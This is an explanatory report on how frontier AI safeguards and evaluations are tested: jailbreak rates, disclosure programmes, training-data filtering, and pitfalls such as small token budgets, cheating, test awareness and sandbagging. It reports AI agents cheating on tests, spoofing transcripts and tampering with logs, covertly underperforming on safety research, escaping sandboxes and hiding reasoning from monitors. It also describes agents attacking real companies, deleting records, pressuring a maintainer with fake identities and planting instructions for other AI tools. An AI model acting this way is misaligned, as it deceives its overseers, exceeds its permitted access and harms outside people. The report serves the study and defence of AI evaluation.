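The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called the change a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That is a generous reading of two data points from one of the best-defended areas. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a UK AISI researcher, reported that the same model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. UK AISI also found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and the jailbroken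 models answered almost as accurately as unprotected ones.

The most recent jailbreaking times are for cyber misuse. The Decoder reports that UK AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify the final version. The cycle therefore ended before the retest, and outsiders have only OpenAI's word that the repair worked. For GPT-5.6, UK AISI had extensive inside access and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card.

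Six hours is far longer than the 10 minutes reported in the talk for areas other than biology, so cyber safeguards may have caught up with where biological ones stood in 2025. But the tests covered different models with different kinds of access, so they can't establish a trend. The times also measure only how hard it is to discover a jailbreak, and once someone shares one, other attackers can use it in hardly any time.

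OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the most severe biological prompts, Astra refused 98.2% and Sol 10.3%. OpenAI had created the prompts to defeat earlier models, which partly explains Sol's low scores. Astra's scores are more informative because half of the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used in training. They still measure only the model's own refusals, without the classifiers around it.

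### Two public measurements

Gray Swan publishes figures on chemical and biological safeguards more regularly than any other organisation. Its benchmarks use jailbreak attacks that seek help with weapons, either in a single message or over a longer conversation, and measure the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. These are three of the newest results.

| Model | Report date (2026) | Chemical | Biological |
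|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Even a low success rate per attempt can add up. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may ban the account long before the hundredth. But the calculation shows why a developer also needs to detect repeated attempts.

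Gray Swan gets its attacks from public contests, which have produced 8.5 million conversations since September 2024. This keeps the attacks up to date, but results from different dates may reflect different attackers. In a contest that ended on 27 November, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

In September 2026, Scale AI tested six models for cyber misuse using 1,849 prompts, each a single message written by a person. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to comply. An AI judge recorded a violation when an answer had an offensive purpose and was specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%.

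With so many prompts, the gap between 44% and 16% is far too large to be due to chance. It could still depend on the judge's rule, since a stricter definition of "specific enough" would lower every rate, but perhaps not equally. The test also used the open-weight model as its developer released it. An attacker can cheaply remove the model's remaining refusals, so even a much lower rate would have meant limited protection.

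Scale AI's percentages are not comparable with Gray Swan's, because the companies used different attacks and different rules for what counts as success. A model that scored 1% on Scale AI's hacking test and 3% on Gray Swan's biology test would not necessarily be three times as easy to misuse for biology as for hacking. Gray Swan's test includes longer conversations, in which an attacker can respond to what the model says, while every Scale AI prompt is a single message. Scale AI's figure is the share of a fixed set of prompts that produced a violation, so it depends heavily on how many hard prompts the set contains. Either company's figures can fairly rank models that took the same version of the same test.

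The GovAI report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says that even within biology, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models. Readers can therefore better judge whether a model has become safer by comparing two results from the same tester, obtained with the same attacks and grading rule.

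### Why refusing too much is also a failure

A model could score perfectly on both tests by refusing every request, but it would be useless to the people who need it most. Oathout and colleagues point out that the people who ask AI models for security help are overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders, and that attackers can turn to a more permissive model when one refuses. Scale AI therefore counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. Its testers write four versions of each topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

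In SecureBio's tests, Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. OpenAI also found a small increase in wrongful refusals in its own biology tests.

Such increases matter because harmless requests are much more common than dangerous ones. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 biology requests were dangerous. At Astra's rates, the safeguards would stop about 8 of the 10 and wrongly refuse about 470 harmless requests, while at Sol's rates they would stop about 7 and wrongly refuse about 100. The test requests are not a sample of ordinary traffic, so the true numbers will differ, and preventing one attack could be worth a great many refusals. To judge whether it is, a developer needs its testers to measure wrongful refusals as well as the attacks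 that get through.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI accepted much more disruption to legitimate users. Under its standard safeguards, Astra completed only 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. For vetted users of OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme, it completed 92%. OpenAI warned before the launch that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Vetting reduces the disruption for defenders who pass it, but a student or a volunteer who maintains free software may find it harder to pass than a large company does.

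### Bug bounties and the software model

Hired testers can't try everything, so some developers also take reports from the public. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who find flaws. Anthropic sees bounties and expert teams as complementary because bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialists find subtler weaknesses that take longer to understand.

Few companies accept reports of jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report them, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. In a broader survey of 264 companies,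 *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws of any kind and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

Existing bounties for jailbreaks involving biological and other mass-casualty weapons heavily restrict participants. Participants need the company's approval to join and must sign a non-disclosure agreement, which at Anthropic covers even flaws the company has fixed. The company grades each report by rules the participant can't see, and it has a reason to rate jailbreaks as less serious than they are, because serious ones are embarrassing. It's also unclear whether participants may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

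Anthropic has a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, but Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic set up the programme after the US government shut down access to Fable 5 over an alleged cyber jailbreak, days after the model's launch. They suspect that cyber has the better programme more because of outside pressure than because of the severity of the risk. Anthropic has also published a scale for grading cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

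Software companies have decades of experience with this problem. Someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and usually gives it a few months to fix the flaw before publishing. Since 1988, a US coordination centre called CERT/CC has handled flaws that affect several companies. In September 2025, UK AISI and the NCSC explored in *From bugs to bypasses* how to adapt this approach to AI safeguards. Professional Security reports that they drew up principles for bounty programmes, which reward people for finding ways past a safeguard, and for programmes to disclose those bypasses. They saw the new bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic as potentially useful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

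Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year and grade them by a common standard. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, and later publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests safeguards for developers, so he brings direct experience to the proposal but also has a stake in outside testing. FLARE-AI, a tool released in July 2026 by researchers at several American universities, is a first step. It sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC.

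The main objection is that a jailbreak is unlike a software bug. A bug often has a definite fix, but Google argues that problems with a model's content take long-term work across several disciplines, and it prefers users to report them through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The speed of OpenAI's and Anthropic's repairs in 2025 supports them, though Anthropic's restructuring shows that some fixes are much bigger than a patch. Publication is also riskier than with software, because a jailbreak that one developer has fixed may still work on another's model. The proposal would therefore let researchers describe their work publicly only at a high level.

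### Removing dangerous material from training

This cycle doesn't work for an open-weight model once its developer has published it, because the developer can't repair the copies that users run themselves. Researchers have therefore tried to keep such models from learning dangerous material by filtering it out of the training data.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether language models trained from scratch without text related to biological threats could be taught that knowledge through further training. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Earlier protections, which developers add after the main training, had struggled to survive more than a few dozen steps of such retraining. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The University of Oxford (2025) described this as over ten times more effective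 than the best previous methods.

That is a strong result for small models, but it doesn't show what a determined group with more data and computing power could do. A larger model may also be able to work out some of the missing knowledge from the science that remains in its training data. Filtering also doesn't stop a user from giving the model a dangerous document.

UK AISI was more cautious after testing filtering in open-weight protein models, which are specialised biological tools. In October 2026 it reported that filtering removed the targeted ability without doing much damage to others, but that the protection did not necessarily last when someone trained the model further. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, which studied a different kind of model, but a developer can't assume that the durability found there will carry over to biological tools.

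Unless filtering proves durable, safeguards on closed models mainly delay misuse, giving governments and companies time to strengthen their defences. UK AISI describes a gap, sometimes called an "adaptation buffer", between when defenders know of an ability or see it coming and when attackers can use it in practice. In cybersecurity this gap may be short, since UK AISI found leading open-weight models only 4 to 7 months behind closed ones.

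## Why a test result can mislead

UK AISI's estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models rests on test scores, which can be wrong in either direction. A model scores too low if testers give it too little computing power or if it holds back, and too high if it cheats. With only a few runs, chance can also raise or lower the score. Tests of behaviour can mislead in another way, because a model may act differently when it recognises a test.

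### Too little computing budget

Testers limit how many tokens an agent may use on a task, mainly to control costs. The limit used to matter little, because most models lost track of the task and wasted any extra budget. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 joint study by UK AISI and Irregular, found that the limit does matter for models released since about November 2025. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. They solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have counted those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

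Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each equal gain cost twice as much as the one before. A single run at the 50-million-token limit still cost UK AISI only about $10 on average and never more than $60. The expense comes from running many tasks several times each.

A token budget is too small if the success rate is still rising when the tokens run out. For this reason, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, recommends reporting a curve of scores at different budgets instead of a single score. Across the study's 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, the fewest tokens used in any successful run was higher for tasks that would take a person longer. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for judging danger. No model completed the simulated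 network attack "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The token limit also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber tasks that the best models could complete with 80% reliability from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend for models from the previous year was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. A slope that much steeper would shorten UK AISI's earlier doubling time from 4.7 months to about 2.9, although the two trends cover different periods.

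More computing doesn't improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. UK AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. If that is right, small budgets should distort cyber results more than results on biology question sets.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one way to test models with large token budgets. Each run gets 5 million to 30 million tokens, and the model summarizes its earlier work when the record gets too long. It may submit up to 999 answers, but the run ends if a second model judges that three or more in a row are equivalent. Allowing so many answers suits tasks where an attacker could keep trying and see what works, but it would overstate the danger where an attacker has only one chance.

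UK AISI now tests frontier models at several token budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and is trying to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for most runs to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that are unlikely to succeed. Testers concerned about criminals who watch their costs can sensibly stop at the budget where the cost per success is lowest. A government might pay far more for a single success, so testers assessing that threat need to use larger budgets.

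### Too few runs

Suppose a model fails a task in all ten of its runs. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26. At 95% confidence, ten failures therefore rule out only success rates above about 26%. (A two-sided interval, which also allows for errors in the other direction, has a slightly higher upper limit of 31%.)

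The same formula works for any number of runs. The last column of the table shows what could happen if an attacker made ten attempts and the true rate were the highest one consistent with the test result.

| Runs, all failures | Highest true success rate still compatible | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 20 | 14% | 78% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 45% |
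| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A tester would need about 300 failures in a row to rule out a success rate above 1%. At UK AISI's average of $10 per run, that would cost about $3,000 for one task and nearly $290,000 for a suite of 96. Few testers will pay that for every task, so it makes sense to concentrate runs on the tasks where a single success would change a decision.

Testers also often do too few runs to compare two models. If one model's true success rate is 30% and another's is 60%, testers need about 40 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

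These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the task works. If a required tool is broken, testers learn no more about the model from a hundred failures than from one. More runs also can't make up for too few tasks, because the model may be unusually good or bad at the ones the testers chose.

A score reported without the number of runs or a range of uncertainty is a reason for suspicion. UK AISI estimates the range for its time horizons by drawing 1,000 random samples from its own tasks and runs and recalculating the result for each. The spread reflects both the choice of tasks and chance differences between runs. The institute has also released optstop, a tool that keeps running tests where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. This gets more information from the same budget, provided the testers choose the stopping rule in advance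 so that they can't stop as soon as they like the result.

### Cheating

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model in the study tried this at least some of the time, though none was prompted to. In the institute's cyber tests, some models searched the internet for the solution, attacked a system that wasn't the target, or probed the testing software in case it leaked the answer. Also in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how testers were scoring them.

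UK AISI found the cheating attempts with an AI monitor that read the transcript of each run. The researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked how many known cases it missed. It may still miss some attempts, so the published rates are minimums. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates.

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
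|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The 95% interval for GPT-5.4 runs from about 11% to 18%, so the order of the three OpenAI models may be due to chance. UK AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheats, and thinks training methods matter a great deal.

UK AISI published no scores from before and after it removed the cheating. It says its staff read transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and that, as far as they know, no model cheated successfully in them. If all 67 of GPT-5.4's detected attempts to cheat had produced a false success, its overall score would have been about 14 percentage points too high. The error on a single hard task could be much larger, because models may cheat most when they can't find an honest solution.

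Other evaluators have had more trouble with cheating, which UK AISI says significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers also have to decide how to score a run in which they catch a model cheating. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have found a legitimate solution without the shortcut. Repeating the run with the shortcut closed would settle the matter, but testers may not have time before a release.

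Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for checking. Models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said it was allowed, and may have misunderstood the rules. UK AISI would prefer developers to train models not to cheat, but notes that people had reported the behaviour more than a year earlier and that it may be hard to remove.

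### Test awareness

Test awareness matters less for capability tests than for tests of behaviour. A model that builds a working exploit has that ability whether or not it suspected a test, but an agent may leave a forbidden file alone because it thinks someone is watching.

In 96% of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The figure comes from UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December. In 100 such runs, only about four would show how the model behaves when it hasn't raised the possibility. Even if it behaved perfectly in all four, the formula above would allow a true rate of bad behaviour of up to 53%. Those four runs might also be unusual in some other way, or the model might have recognised the test without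 writing that it had.

The model may have considered the possibility and then carried on as normal, so the 96% does not show how often its behaviour changed. Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to showing this. Its investigators use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and a judge scores whether awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little or nothing about which way those choices went or how much they changed the results.

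*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, although one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and telling it the wrong purpose moved them in the opposite direction. Some of the models with the largest gaps were those that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

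A small experiment on a Claude model fits this result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The line revealed both that the task was a test and what it was testing, and either could explain the drop. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. If the result holds, a low cheating rate is weaker evidence of honesty for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1.

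Testers therefore have to measure the effect of test awareness for each model, for example by running the same task with and without clues that it is a test, rather than marking every good result down a little. They can also compare test results with real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, simulations of deployment, and audits in which testers actively look for bad behaviour.

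Making tests more realistic also helps, but is difficult. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that it had placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and tried to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, worked out who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Testers should take bad behaviour seriously even if the model says it believes the situation is simulated, because that stated belief may be an excuse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it attacked were not real. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The study found similar results in models from other companies.

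### Covert underperformance

A model sandbags when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of UK AISI's findings, says that at the end of 2025 the institute had seen models do this when prompted but had no evidence that they did it spontaneously. Prompted sandbagging has since become harder to detect. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on tests without being detected when researchers told it to evade monitoring.

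In November 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra had underperformed on safety research without being asked to. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI gave Astra matched coding tasks and described them either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the stated purpose was safety and about 16% when it was capability, without saying that it was doing worse work. Staff had also seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown almost no such gap.

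OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about work such as teaching models to evade monitors, but did not find the exact cause. It said that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right, and the researchers would at least have known from a refusal that the result was unreliable.

Dangerous-capability tests involve tasks a model may well object to, such as breaking into a network or planning work with a virus. Astra's case shows that a low score on such a test could reflect reluctance, even if the model never refuses. Training a helpful-only version removes most refusals, but testers can't assume it also removes quiet underperformance.

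The case doesn't show that Astra held back on its dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI measured the gap on safety research, so nobody can use it to correct a score on hacking or biology. Astra also probably didn't hold back much on the cyber tests, since its scores were high enough that OpenAI placed it at the Critical threshold. Underperformance would matter more for a model that scored just below a threshold, because that score might allow the company to release it with weaker safeguards.

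Evidence from other models is mixed. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested whether five frontier models worked less well for organisations or causes they liked less. All five had consistent preferences and refused more often for those they liked less. On a simple question-answering test, two models were slightly more accurate for those they preferred, by less than one percentage point, while one showed the opposite pattern. On complex agent tasks, they found no difference due to preference. The study didn't measure sandbagging directly, but the results suggest that a model with clear preferences doesn't necessarily do worse work because of them.

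Testers can look for underperformance by giving a model the same task with different stated purposes, as OpenAI did. An unexplained gap between the scores is a warning sign, and so is failing easy tasks after solving harder ones of the same kind. Neither check would expose a model that held back equally however the task was described. Testers can train such a model further on examples of good performance to see whether its score jumps, but this requires deeper access than outsiders usually get. According to Apollo Research (2026), the European Union's Code of Practice requires methods of eliciting a model's abilities that reduce the risk of sandbagging.

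### Reading transcripts as a check

Transcripts can reveal several of these problems, but large evaluations produce far more text than people can read, so testers use AI to choose which parts people should read. UK AISI has released Inspect Scout, which analyses transcripts in bulk, and Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the record.

A search of test transcripts can miss incidents if it leaves out relevant transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had reached real outside systems during tests. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and these contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for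 signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The larger search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring about obvious cases, but the review depended on one Claude model recognising bad behaviour by another.

*Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both helped to debug the systems used to test them. A misaligned model could sabotage those systems. Using a different developer's model to check the results would reduce that risk, though it wouldn't help with behaviour that every model tends to overlook.

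A quick reading of a test run can also mislead. When peralice first looked at runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations made the grader seem wrong. A closer look at the code showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions. Reviewers therefore need to check a model's explanations against what it did.

Models' written reasoning is also becoming less complete. UK AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the specific action that broke the rules. Models can also solve longer problems without writing anything down. In the institute's December study, Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes.

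Reading only a model's actions has limits too. In the same study, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched what they did but not what they wrote. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

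### How much confidence remains

Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports some of the evidence, including a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox where the model used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also said that the model often suspects it is being tested, which makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

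The fall from 39% to 3.1% is large and could reflect better training. It could also partly reflect the model getting better at spotting traps, and the company hasn't published enough to separate the two effects. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about this question for models newer than Mythos 5.

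Some evaluators had lost confidence in these tests earlier. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research saw so much test awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the same model and named test awareness as its main concern about the alignment assessment.

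OpenAI's evidence on Astra is also mixed. Astra did well in the company's test based on the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that it is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. However, UK AISI found Astra more likely than earlier OpenAI models to carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations. The tests used different situations, so the results don't contradict each other, but Astra's good behaviour in one didn't carry over to the other.

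In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) writes that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Some sources said the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for monitors. Some insiders think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that it may hold models back even if that hurts the company.

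These doubts don't directly refute Anthropic's rating, because the employees were talking about unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones. The sources are also anonymous, and outsiders can't examine the tests behind their fears. But if models are learning to hide their reasoning, the next low rating will need better evidence than rare bad behaviour in tests the model can recognise.

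All these problems cast more doubt on claims that a model can't or wouldn't do something than on a successful attack that testers have checked for cheating. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to include safety margins when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Those margins may need to be wide for cyber tests, because UK AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million.

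## Keeping tests from harming real systems and people

A good cyber test gives a capable agent plenty of time, useful tools and a hard target, usually with the agent's safeguards off. These conditions also make the agent dangerous to anyone it can reach. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that agents in their cyber tests had acted against real systems or people. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester disclosed further cases on 4 August, the same day as UK AISI.

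### OpenAI: agents that broke out

In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the hacking benchmark ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated the incident with METR, says several models powered the agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face (METR, 2026). CPO Magazine traces the board to an agent whose task was effectively impossible. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that as that agent's computing budget ran down, it handed its work to a newer agent with more budget left, which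 then assigned jobs to the others.

The attack grew out of a larger effort to cheat. Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood Research, recounts that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Some agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and got into Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

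noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Testers who check transcripts for cheating therefore also need a record that the agent can't alter, such as network logs kept on a separate machine.

### Anthropic: a connection nobody knew was open

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own cyber tests for similar cases. It found three, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three occurred during capture-the-flag tasks in an environment from Irregular. The prompts told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither company knew.

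In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, expecting the fictional target to install it. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms, which routinely install new packages to check them. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the firm's live database.

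In the third case, an internal research model could not reach its intended target. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In July Anthropic presented the stop as encouraging. When Anthropic later reran the model from points in the same transcript, the model usually kept attacking, so the original stop may have been luck.

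In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems in January 2026 after it was unable to abort its task. This case brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic has examined it less closely than the others, but its preliminary view is that this case was no more severe.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. After a fuller investigation, it changed its explanation, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing the attack. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the original run one at a time, and they judged 79% to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real for only about 1%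 of its actions. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

### UK AISI: internet access by choice

UK AISI was using seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

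UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the change, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent real people messages and files, some containing harmful code, and planted instructions meant for other people's AI coding tools.

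The maintainer rejected the change, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects outside the test. It acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented worse outcomes, and that such vigilance might not stop a more capable agent.

### Comparing the causes

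OpenAI's agents broke through the company's barrier using a flaw that nobody had known about. Testers can't fix such flaws in advance, so they need further barriers behind any that might fail.

Anthropic's problem, a missing barrier, would have been much easier to prevent. Anthropic lists measures that could have prevented the incidents, including checking before the tests began whether a machine in the environment could reach an outside address.

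UK AISI knew that its barrier was open. It had accepted that risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. A technical check would not have helped because the system was working as configured, so someone needed to review whether the risk was still acceptable.

The harm from an incident depended on more than the kind of barrier. UK AISI's agents had open access from the start and apparently failed to compromise anyone. Anthropic's models broke into real companies with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic points out that its models, unlike OpenAI's, did not have to break out of anything. This matters for judging the models' behaviour but makes little difference to a company whose database they entered.

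In all three organisations' tests, some agents had tasks they could not complete as intended. OpenAI's message board began with such a task. Two of Anthropic's first three incidents started when the model had trouble reaching its simulated target. In some of UK AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that every solution lay outside the permitted scope. UK AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, but doesn't consider this a full explanation, because some agents overstepped even with the instructions they needed.

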